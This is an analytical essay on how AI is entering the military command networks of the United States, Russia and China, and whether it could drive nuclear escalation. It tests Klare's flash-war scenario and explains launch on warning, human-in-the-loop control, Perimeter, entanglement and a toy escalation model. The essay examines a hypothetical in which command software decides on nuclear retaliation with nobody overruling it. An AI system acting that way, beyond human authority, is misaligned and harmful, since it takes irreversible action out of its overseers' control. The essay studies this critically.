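# AI command systems and nuclear escalation between the United States, Russia and China

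## The scenario and the five claims it rests on

A command network is the set of sensors, communications, software and staff through which a state monitors a battle, weighs its options and sends orders. The United States, Russia and China all have nuclear weapons, and as far as outsiders can tell, all three are building artificial intelligence (AI) into their command networks. In July 2023 Michael Klare, an American scholar of peace and security, considered a war between such networks in The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War*. He imagined the Joint All-Domain Command and Control system (JADC2) commanding all US forces, while Russia's National Defence Control Centre and China's Multi-Domain Precision Warfare command their countries' forces. In the scenario, all three systems make errors and "hallucinate", meaning that they produce plausible but unfounded results. Klare called the outcome of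 such a war "entirely unpredictable" and potentially catastrophic.

He describes a war between the United States and "Russia or China (or both)", without specifying which. His only worked example involves just the United States and China. A clash near Taiwan or in the South China Sea grows, JADC2 orders heavy bombardment of bases and command systems in China, and China hits American facilities in return. The JADC2 software then makes a "lightning decision" to retaliate with tactical nuclear weapons, and nobody overrules it.

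Klare had described a version of this scenario three years earlier that required less capable machines. In *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (Klare, 2020), people might keep the final authority to launch, while software assesses the enemy's moves and narrows down the possible responses. One country's software wrongly indicates that an attack is coming. Other computers order preparations for a retaliatory strike, the rival's systems detect the preparations and order their own, and the cycle escalates to nuclear war. Klare calls this a flash war, after the "flash crash" that trading algorithms can cause on a stock market. The older version is the better one to test because it requires so much less of the technology.

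The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up, had also worried about this. In a passage that The Nation quotes, it had already warned of "challenging and untested complexities of interaction" between AI-enabled weapons. But such a warning is not evidence that the scenario will happen. Judging the scenario requires knowing what these networks do, how a nuclear launch is supposed to work, and where in the process a machine could do harm.

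### From sensor to order

An exercise at the Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in August 2020 shows how a non-nuclear command network can work. Sensors in the air and on the ground tracked a simulated enemy. AI-enabled computers at a base in Washington state processed the data and sent fire instructions to artillery back at Yuma. The whole sequence supposedly took place "within 20 seconds," a figure The Nation takes from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. People with maps and telephones go through the same steps more slowly. They detect an object, identify it, decide whether and how to attack it, order a unit to do so, and check the result. Software can take over any one of these steps without the others, so the phrase "AI-enabled" means little until one knows which step the software performs.

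Much of the software is decision support, which assesses a situation or proposes options but leaves the decision to a person. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, sorts it by function. Descriptive software organizes data to show the current situation, such as where an enemy's ships are. Predictive software estimates where the ships will go, and prescriptive software recommends what to do about them. SIPRI argues that even a purely descriptive display can push a commander towards an aggressive reading through its layout or wording.

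Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the part of a command network that warns of nuclear attack and carries the order to use nuclear weapons. The American system is the best documented. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe a "system of systems" with over 250 components, built piecemeal since the 1950s. Infrared satellites and ground radars warn of an attack. Phone lines, undersea cables, radios and other satellites connect command posts, some of them in aircraft, to the missiles, submarines and bombers.

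NC3 has to meet two conflicting demands. A president's launch order must always get through, even if nuclear explosions have wrecked half the network, and no weapon may ever go off without that order. Cortino and Murphy call this the "always/never" requirement. It partly explains the suspicion of new software in NC3, because whatever makes a launch faster and more reliable may also make a mistaken one easier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025), written as groundwork for exercises on AI in NC3, concentrates on the three functions in its title, which are where AI is most likely to enter.

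AI can also contribute to nuclear escalation without being part of NC3, because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a constellation of hardened satellites that carries messages for both. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear missiles. Specialists call this sharing entanglement. It is dangerous because a strike on one kind of force may look like a strike on the other. SIPRI gives the example of a state that uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system serving both nuclear and conventional forces. The attacker may want only to hamper a conventional campaign, but the target believes its nuclear deterrent is under attack and responds accordingly.

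### Thirty minutes

Suppose Russia launches intercontinental missiles at the United States. In a timeline by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), an American satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust about one minute after launch, during the powered phase of flight, which lasts four to seven minutes. Ground radars detect the missiles later in their flight. Infrared sensors and radars work on different physical principles, so one fault is less likely to produce false readings in both. American procedure calls for agreement between them before a warning is given the highest credibility.

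The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* breaks the warning process into four steps. Surveillance collects the data, and correlation combines them with intelligence. In the warning step, staff check the automated displays by holding voice conferences with the sensor sites. The last step, assessment, is an estimate of how likely it is that an attack is under way, and it rests partly on the judgement of the commander of the joint US-Canadian air defence command. People can therefore question a warning well before the president hears of it.

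Officers next bring the president into an emergency conference, describe the attack and explain the options. The president may take advice but needs nobody's consent, as the Congressional Research Service explains. He picks a prepared plan from the briefcase an aide carries near him. If there is time, he can instead ask Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces, to prepare another. He identifies himself with codes from a card and gives the order. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, described the arrangement as "designed for speed and decisiveness".

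A missile's flight time limits how long the United States has to detect an attack and respond. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the American coast may take half that. Launching a response takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-based ones, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so a 30-minute flight leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for warning and decision combined. The president would have less than ten of those minutes, according to estimates that the Congressional Research Service cites.

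The time to decide may be even shorter. According to a 1975 RAND report, among the declassified papers that the National Security Archive (2019) published, American Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If the missiles must be that high before the enemy's warheads arrive, the president would have to decide by about minute 23, or by about minute 8 if the attack came from close offshore. Regional wars can be faster still. Klare points to newer missiles with flight times as short as five minutes. They are meant for targets such as radars and command posts, and some can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

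The hurry is needed for only one option, launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report incoming missiles and before they land. The option is attractive because missiles in silos, and the command system itself, might not survive to retaliate later. An official history of the US Strategic Air Command from 1968, which the National Security Archive reproduces in part, suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. The Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote the option into American war plans. The drawback is that a false alarm could trigger a launch. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress asked for, Chambers, Warden and colleagues name this as one of the fears behind the debate.

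The alternative is to wait for impact and strike back with whatever remains. Submarines at sea would probably survive, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. Waiting gives the president more time and makes retaliation for a false alarm less likely, as the Council on Foreign Relations observes, but it means accepting nuclear explosions on American soil. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the prompt option reply that a president can always choose to wait, and that in present conditions no president would mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out Russian attack. That reply depends heavily on peacetime conditions, but Klare's scenario starts in the middle of a war, with missiles already in the air, when an ambiguous signal is much easier to believe.

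The three powers also differ in how fast they could act. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep forces that they can launch within minutes on a single leader's order. China has a policy of no first use, typically keeps warheads apart from launchers in peacetime, and may require a collective decision. All of this would slow a Chinese launch, so bad advice from an AI system would take longer to have an effect.

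### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials describe the degree of human control by a person's place in the decision "loop". With a person in the loop, the machine waits for approval before acting. With a person on the loop, the machine acts on its own while a supervisor watches and can halt it. With people out of the loop, the machine acts without human input, which is how Cortino and Murphy define autonomous command and control. If the officer at the desk fails to respond because he freezes or has only four seconds, the attack does not happen when he is in the loop, but it goes ahead when he is on the loop.

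The United States has promised to keep a person in the loop on nuclear use, and in November 2024 it agreed with China on the need for human control. But SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds no consensus among states on what such control means in practice.

The loop terms describe who approves an action, but not whether the approval is meaningful. In the month of Klare's essay, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Artificial Escalation’* presented a short film, made for the Future of Life Institute, in which the United States and China go to war in 2032 after both have put AI throughout their NC3. People take part in the decisions throughout, but they defer to the software and so hand over control "under the illusion that they still have it". Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to accept a machine's output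 over other evidence or one's own judgement. The film describes a kind of disaster that formal human control would not prevent, though it proves nothing about real officers. SIPRI makes much the same point about decision support, which it sees as a greater threat to the conditions people need for exercising judgement than to their presence in the decision.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

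*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND monograph, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because these thresholds exist in people's minds, one side can cross one without noticing, and escalation often happens this way.

Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. For example, during the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired ballistic missiles at Israel, hoping to improve its position in a war that was going badly.

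Inadvertent escalation also results from a deliberate act, but the side that takes it does not foresee that the other side will see it as crossing a threshold. In 1995 NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a target in western Bosnia purely because the weapon suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in that conflict as a major escalation.

Accidental escalation starts from a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorised act. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely indicated an American missile attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors he believed it was a computer error, as Klare recounts. If they had launched missiles in response, the escalation would have been accidental.

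Klare's scenario includes accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation. The hallucinated attack is an accident. Bombing command systems in China only to win a conventional battle risks inadvertent escalation, a kind of danger that worried planners throughout the Cold War. SIPRI (2026) describes how conventional operations can make the target fear an imminent nuclear strike on its leadership, so that it feels it must use its weapons or lose them. Firing tactical nuclear weapons in reply is deliberate, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better sensors would help prevent false reports of missiles, but they would not prevent escalation after a real strike that the attacker thought was harmless and the sensors reported accurately.

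Truly inadvertent wars are rare, according to the MIT Center for International Studies, and few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which two governments go from peace to war without intending to. It is less relevant to Klare's scenario, in which governments have already chosen to fight and the open question is how far they will escalate.

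### The five claims

The scenario is really a bundle of claims, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others:

1. The American, Russian and Chinese command networks rely on AI and touch nuclear forces.
2. The networks can drive each other upward faster than people can intervene.
3. Errors spread from one network to another.
4. A third network makes matters worse than they would be with two.
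5. Nobody can predict the result well enough to deter such a war or to manage it.

If the networks make no serious use of AI anywhere near nuclear forces, the other four claims matter much less. Those four are fairly independent of one another. Two networks that never made an error could still answer every alert with a higher one. A false report could spread from one side to the other and cause brief alarm without starting a spiral. A spiral could also be predictable. If it always ended the same way, leaders could foresee the outcome and would have a powerful reason to stay out, which is how deterrence is supposed to work.

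None of the five claims requires a machine to have authority to launch nuclear weapons. The claim about reliance on AI requires only software that sorts warning data or shares a satellite link with nuclear forces. Errors can spread even through machines that only inform people. For example, software on one side may falsely report an attack, officers then raise the alert, and the other side's sensors correctly report the raised alert. A third power's network can make this worse just by monitoring and reporting events. The result can be unpredictable simply because frightened people are acting on reports from all these systems.

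Of the five claims, only the one about speed might require software to do more than advise. In a slow version of the scenario, hurried officers accept one piece of escalatory advice after another, and the software never acts on its own. In a flash war, software must be able to raise alerts, jam signals or fire conventional weapons before anyone can stop it. Governments would have to delegate that authority, but all of these actions fall below the nuclear threshold. A government could therefore keep its promise that only a person will order a nuclear launch even if all five claims were true.

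## How far the American, Russian and Chinese command networks are automated

Public sources are almost enough to establish whether the American command network relies on AI and is connected to nuclear forces, because generals testify to Congress about their software and contractors advertise theirs. China publishes principles but very little about the systems themselves. Russia publishes even less, and much of what people repeat about its systems comes from retired officers or official boasting. For each system, it therefore matters whether forces already use it, a government has only announced it, or outsiders have inferred it from a technical journal or a satellite launch.

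### The United States

JADC2 has always been the name of an effort to connect the sensors and weapons of the different American services, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each built their own parts. No single machine commands all American forces as JADC2 does in Klare's scenario. The Pentagon later added "Combined" to the name to include allies, making it CJADC2, and in early 2024 it announced that a first, minimal version was working. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was still telling the Pentagon that progress depended on a comprehensive framework. Hays (2026) connects the effort to nuclear forces, writing in *On the Precipice*, a study of American NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, that the modernised nuclear network must align with CJADC2.

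American forces use Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon team working on computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. It is now the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform on which staff combine intelligence and develop targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. That is about one target every 86 seconds. AI-enabled targeting is therefore already in service, at a pace that makes careful checking difficult. The pace doesn't prove that staff approved targets without checking them, because a large staff can check many in parallel.

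The United States is developing more AI for military command. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to supply advanced models (Klare 2026). In January 2026 the Department of War, also still called the Department of Defense, adopted an AI strategy that makes AI a central pillar of national power, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. One project in the strategy, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Agent Network would come much closer to JADC2 as Klare describes it than anything in service, but it is still in development.

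The nuclear side is moving more slowly. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their example of continuing progress is cybersecurity for NC3. Both had written two years earlier about the dangers of bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command, so they had no obvious reason to understate its progress.

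In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran Maven in its first years, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. This is hard to reconcile with the Senate testimony of General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, in March 2025. Cotton said his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and saw opportunities for adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture (testimony reproduced in Hays). Shanahan quotes from this testimony himself. The two statements are consistent only if "directly" has a narrow meaning, covering, for example, software that declares an attack to be real or recommends a launch. On that reading, AI in American NC3 is partly fielded in peripheral functions and planned for decision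 support, and there is no public evidence that it is used to assess an attack.

A SIPRI survey that looks at individual equipment and programmes finds a similar pattern. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) reviewed official documents and technical, media and industry reports. She lists places where AI may have entered US nuclear forces or is entering them now, including a communications terminal for bomber crews, sensor pods for the B-52 bomber, warhead stockpile management, and the national laboratories' use of OpenAI models. Most of these uses involve diagnostics, maintenance and testing, and hardly any involve the nuclear decision itself.

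Part of the reason is the age of the equipment. Automation in this field dates back at least to SAGE, an air defence network that the United States began in the early 1950s, which used computers to turn radar reports into a picture of approaching bombers. But machine learning needs digital data, and many NC3 components still use analogue technology, as Hays notes. Engineers are only now replacing them with digital ones. The old equipment has been an unintended safeguard against AI, and modernisation will remove it.

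No public document places AI in the order path, which runs from the president to the weapons. Congress declared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human actions.

The strongest pressure for full automation comes from missile defence. Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is still mostly a plan. It calls for interceptors in orbit that can hit a missile while its engines are burning. The engines burn for four to seven minutes, and detecting the launch takes about the first minute. If the interceptor then took two minutes to reach the missile, people would have about one to four minutes to confirm the launch, identify the missile and approve the shot. Designers therefore have a strong reason to let software choose the interceptor and perhaps release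 it, under rules that people approved beforehand. The Aegis and Patriot air defence systems already have automatic firing modes.

Firing an interceptor is not a nuclear launch, so Golden Dome could be fully automatic without breaking any American promise. But it would target the other side's nuclear missiles. If a fully automatic system mistook a Russian or Chinese test for an attack, it would fire first on that country's strategic forces without a human decision.

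### Russia

The National Defence Control Centre, Klare's Russian network, opened in Moscow in December 2014 as a headquarters where officers collect reports from across the armed forces and direct operations. One part handles the strategic nuclear forces and another handles combat operations, so nuclear and conventional command share a building. Russian officials have boasted about the centre's supercomputer, but having one doesn't show that the centre uses AI, and no independent evidence shows how much of its work relies on machine learning. The 2022 invasion of Ukraine is also evidence against a seamless automated network. Russian columns outran their supplies, and units in the field talked over unencrypted radios and ordinary mobile phones.

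Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase, the Cheget, that connects them to the nuclear command system. For early warning, Russia has a ring of large Voronezh radars and a small group of Tundra satellites, first launched in 2015. Software certainly processes the radar and satellite data, as it has since Soviet times, but we can only guess whether any of it now uses machine learning.

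Russia may be doing more to automate other countries' command networks than its own, because its weapons make opponents want faster software. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* points to Moscow's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, both of which leave an opponent less time to respond after detecting a launch.

Perimeter, the Soviet system that Western writers call the Dead Hand, relies on a human crew to order a launch, according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with people who knew the programme. This makes it less automated than in the popular legend, in which a computer launches the whole arsenal by itself after losing contact with Moscow. In a crisis, the high command first has to activate the system. A small crew of officers in a deep bunker then waits to see whether they lose contact with the leadership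 and whether sensors for light, ground shock and radiation detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If both happen, the crew can fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters in place of warheads. As the rockets fly across the country, they broadcast the launch order to any surviving missiles.

The Soviet military tested a command rocket in November 1984 and put Perimeter into service the following year. According to Hoffman, designers had also considered a version with no crew, but the Soviet leadership rejected it. This is among the best available evidence of how a government behaves when it has the technology to let a machine launch its missiles and a strong motive to do so.

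Russian officers say Perimeter still exists. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 2011 that it was on combat duty, and Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same force, said in 2018 that it had been improved. Neither explained what had changed. Outsiders do not know whether the system now runs all the time, whether a crew still makes the final decision, or which sensors feed it. No public evidence supports claims that modern AI runs Perimeter. The system Hoffman describes doesn't need AI, since it is essentially a short checklist that leaves the last step to officers.

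Despite its reputation, the partly automated Perimeter system can reduce the pressure to act on a false alarm. A leader who fears that the first warheads will kill him and cut his communications has to launch on warning or not at all. With Perimeter active he can wait, because retaliation will follow even if he dies. But the system reassures only its owner. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, taunted Donald Trump with a reference to the Dead Hand, as Perimeter is also known, and the next day Trump announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines. Nobody outside Russia can inspect the system, and it became part of the quarrel mostly because of its reputation.

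Russia's command network is clearly connected to its nuclear forces, but the network's reliance on AI is still inferred from the country's ambitions and rhetoric.

### China

Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which Klare's scenario treats as a Chinese system, is a concept for how to fight. The Pentagon's 2022 report on China's military described it as a "core operational concept" of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. A network using big data and AI finds the weak points in the American way of operating, and forces from several services then strike them together. The concept is part of a broader ambition that Chinese strategists call "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up sensing, planning and command.

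The PLA's fielded systems are better documented on the sensing side. The Department of War's latest assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), counts more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of surveillance and reconnaissance. A new Information Support Force runs the PLA's networks. In October 2024 the joint operations centre of the Eastern Theatre Command, which covers Taiwan, led an exercise around the island that partly tested how well different services could work under one command. These satellites, networks and joint command arrangements make a networked war possible without requiring much AI.

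The most important change is in early warning. China's traditional posture was to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate later. It is now working towards what the PLA calls an "early warning counterstrike", the Chinese counterpart of launch on warning. According to the Department of War, China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the alert. Such a counterstrike requires the ability to launch missiles in quick succession, and the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles this way from a training centre in December 2024. It has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles intended for an early warning counterstrike.

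If an American missile took half an hour to arrive, China would have about 26 minutes to confirm the attack, decide and launch. The Department of War expects China to keep refining its launch-on-warning posture for the rest of the decade. SIPRI estimates that China has only about 34 warheads deployed on missiles or at bomber bases and keeps the rest in storage, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, so a missile in a silo may not carry a warhead. If that estimate is right, China has made more progress on the sensors and missiles for launching on warning than on deploying the warheads.

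The new posture could also lead China to break its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China would launch on warning, before a nuclear explosion had confirmed the attack. If the warning were false, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons while believing that it was keeping its promise.

Saalman cites a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, which concludes that Chinese nuclear orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the launch units. They would bypass the joint commands that run a conventional campaign. Warning data instead pass through command posts in the theatres, the PLA's regional commands. This matters for entanglement, as the next part shows.

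AI's role in these systems is mostly inferred. Saalman's survey links it to decision-making and situational awareness in Chinese radars, early-warning platforms and nuclear-capable bombers, and to precision guidance in the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Much of her evidence comes from trade and technical reports, which tend to describe what a product is supposed to do. Such claims can also be misreported when others cite them. The Irregular Warfare Center cites a February 2026 SIPRI analysis as documenting Chinese use of AI to manage warships and of language models to evaluate threats. Saalman's survey, from the same month, lists both uses under India.

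Chinese researchers worry more about American AI. The New York Times reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies in November 2026. In one of them, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026), two scholars at the Academy of Military Sciences suggest that AI could cut the American nuclear decision from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a hypothetical, and nothing known about American NC3 supports it. Other researchers fear that AI will find the mobile missiles that China counts on for retaliation. The investigation does not show that AI can do this either. But even before American AI has found any launchers, the fear of it could make the Chinese posture more dangerous by pushing Beijing towards launching on warning, since a missile that might not survive an attack is more useful if launched before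 the attack lands.

### One strike, two readings

Suppose the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan, and Chinese conventional missiles are sinking American ships. American staff use targeting software to rank whatever helps those missiles find their targets. A Chinese theatre command post ranks near the top because it passes on the ships' positions. Officers check the entry, a commander approves it, and aircraft destroy the post with conventional bombs.

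By every measure in the American software, the strike has worked, because the system records a hit on a command post, fewer radio emissions from the area and, some hours later, fewer missiles fired at the fleet.

The same event looks different in Beijing because, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's report, theatre command posts also collect, analyse and distribute early-warning data. China therefore loses both a conventional headquarters and some of the data that would show incoming nuclear missiles. It would be reasonable for a program that looks for signs of a nuclear first strike to raise its estimate, since an attacker planning one would want to disable the defender's early warning first. The satellites still show no launch, but some of the radar data meant to confirm their readings no longer arrive. China's leaders can now either accept a warning from satellites alone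 or give up on launching before impact. They are still able to fire because the direct line from the Central Military Commission to the launch units works.

Neither side's software has made an error in this example, so more accurate sensors would not help. A note in the American database that the post has a nuclear role would help, but someone would first have to know about that role. Officers working through a few dozen targets a day might stop to ask about it, but they could more easily miss the question with a thousand targets a day. Maven could therefore matter a great deal to nuclear escalation, even though it has no nuclear function.

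The same could happen in reverse. The Department of War expects the PLA to attack American command, communications and surveillance systems early in a war. It thinks the PLA is probably developing jammers against the extremely high frequency satellite links that the US military uses. Nuclear and conventional forces share the hardened satellites that use this band. China might jam them to slow down a carrier group, but Strategic Command would see its link to the nuclear forces weaken.

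The one real case of a conventional attack on a nuclear warning sensor came in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones damaged a Voronezh early-warning radar near Armavir, in southern Russia. American officials were alarmed, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. So a strike on a warning sensor doesn't set off anything automatically, and people can recognise that an attack is isolated. The case is only partly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons that could have followed the drones, and Russia's other sensors were still working. In a war between the United States and China, the attacker could follow up with nuclear missiles and would probably be hitting many nodes in the same week.

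### Would any government let a machine launch?

The obvious objection to worrying about automated command networks is that no government will let a machine decide to launch, so a nuclear war would still require a human decision however automated the networks are. The title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* sums up this objection.

There are good reasons to believe the premise. Leaders guard the power to launch nuclear weapons more closely than any other, and a hacker or a faulty sensor could set off a machine that can launch without them. Automatic launch has little military benefit for a country with submarines at sea, since it can retaliate hours or days later. Nobody has data from real nuclear wars to train or test such a system. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared a surprise attack on its leadership, but it still left the final launch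 step to officers.

The United States publicly promised to keep a person in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping then made a similar commitment in 2024. After a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*.

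These promises are weaker than they appear. The 2024 agreement is not legally binding and does not include Russia. Saalman points out that a year later, in a white paper on arms control, China went back to calling for human control over "relevant weapon systems", without singling out nuclear ones. Shanahan notes that the first draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included a sentence about nuclear weapons, which was cut before publication. Even so, the case against delegation rests on what leaders want for themselves, which is more reliable than a communiqué. The objection is probably right that none of the three countries will knowingly let software launch nuclear weapons in the next few years.

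AI could contribute to nuclear escalation without making launch decisions. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology accepts that nobody is giving those decisions to AI, but says AI will now shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch. Shanahan makes the same argument in more detail. For example, a vision model might label a vehicle in a satellite image as a missile launcher. An analyst uses a language model to summarise a week of such reports, and the summary goes into a briefing on the enemy's intentions. When a warning comes, the officers assessing it find it more credible because they have already read that the enemy is dispersing its launchers. They offer the president options drawn up for a real attack. A person has approved every step, and none of the software is part of the nuclear command, control and communications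 system (NC3). The president may not know that AI played a part, so Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

People who oppose delegation often favour this earlier use. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) argues against reducing human involvement in launch decisions but urges the Department of War to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast laid out a serious argument for such tools before disagreeing with it. The argument is that a president with a few minutes to decide is in an impossible position, and software that picks out the relevant information and lists possible courses of action could help. If it spotted a false alarm two minutes sooner than the staff did, everyone would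 be safer.

A weakness of the reply is that intelligence reached presidents through fallible people and machines long before AI, and Shanahan concedes that some of the effects may not differ much from those of the past. Anyone arguing that AI makes things worse would have to show that its errors are more frequent, harder to notice or more alike than those of the analysts it replaces. No public evidence from inside any of the three networks settles that.

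The United States has promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, so the promise covers the information the president receives as well as the order. To keep the promise for information, officials would have to trace which models had influenced a warning assessment, including models in conventional systems like Maven. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, by Shanahan's count, and far more networks feed, or could feed, into them.

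## How opposing command networks could drive each other to escalate

The American and Chinese command networks are connected indirectly, because each monitors the other side's forces. They share no data link, and each side would treat one as a security vulnerability. If American warships leave port in a hurry, Chinese satellites photograph the empty piers and Chinese receivers pick up the extra radio traffic. Chinese officers may respond by dispersing missile launchers, which American satellites photograph in turn.

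A rival reacts to whatever its sensors pick up, including things that no leader meant as a signal. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the US Air Force test-fired an intercontinental missile from Vandenberg in California. Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* cites the launch as a case of subordinates failing to act in the spirit of their commanders' intentions, which Soviet observers had no way to know.

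### From Schelling's burglar to interacting alerts

The economist Thomas Schelling described the human version of this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, which gives him a reason to shoot first. The householder can work this out, so he has a reason to shoot first too. Schelling asked whether a temptation to attack that was too small to matter by itself could grow in the same way between two governments, as each allowed for the other's fear. In his models, whether it grew depended on how the two sides adjusted to each other.

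In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken looked for the causes of escalation in the organisations beneath leaders rather than in the leaders' minds. He argued that each superpower had connected its warning sensors so tightly to its forces that commanders on one side quickly learned of an alert on the other. They might not know what the alert meant, but they had to protect their bombers and command posts in case an attack was coming. The other side could see those precautions and respond in turn. Over several rounds, an alert that began at sea could spread to air and land forces without anyone deciding to escalate. Bracken saw a precedent in the interlocking mobilisations of 1914.

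In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, the Soviet Union responded with real preparations, which included readying nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. American intelligence noticed, but Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US air forces in Europe, advised his commander not to raise the alert level of American forces in response. The exercise ended a few days later.

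Historians disagree about how frightened Moscow was. Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that later accounts greatly exaggerate the danger. Even so, a simulated alert produced a real one, and the advice of one officer, Perroots, stopped it from going further. He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known what he learned afterwards. Better sensors may not always calm a crisis, since a fuller picture of the Soviet preparations might have led him to recommend an American alert.

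### A two-sided model

Simple arithmetic shows when such a loop dies out and when it runs away. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real forces. Suppose one side raises its alert level by 1 unit. The other then raises its own by that amount multiplied by a number called the reaction strength. The first side responds to that rise in the same way, and so on.

If both sides have a reaction strength of 0.6, the successive responses to a disturbance of size 1 are 0.6, 0.36 and 0.22, and the disturbance fades. If both have a reaction strength of 1.2, the responses are 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73, and they keep growing. The responses fade when the product of the two reaction strengths is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. A side at 1.5 facing one at 0.6 gives a product of 0.9, so one government's restraint can offset the other's stronger reactions. A third power would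 complicate this, because each rise could then draw more than one response.

A loop of escalation can be dangerous even if it fades. If the first rise is one unit and each later rise is 0.6 times the one before, all the rises on both sides add up to 2.5 units. If each is 0.9 times the one before, they add up to 10. If a step at level 4, such as moving warheads to launchers, would convince the rival that war was coming, the networks with the 0.9 ratio could reach it even though each rise was smaller than the last.

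Speed is a separate variable in the model. Suppose senior leaders need an hour to understand what is happening and step in. The table shows how large the latest response would be by then.

| Time per response | Responses in an hour | Latest response at 0.6 | Latest response at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3 | 0.22 | 1.73 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 0.05 | 2.99 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 0.002 | 8.9 |

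Faster machines make an unstable pair of command networks escalate much further within the hour, but they make a stable pair settle sooner. Anyone who expects AI to cause a spiral therefore has to show that reaction strengths are above 1, or that AI will push them there, and not just that AI speeds up command.

AI could make opposing command networks more or less likely to escalate. Software that monitors more sensors will detect more of a rival's preparations, and if its designers fear missing an attack more than raising a false alarm, it will recommend responding to many of them. But a program trained to recognize routine exercises could advise officers to ignore one.

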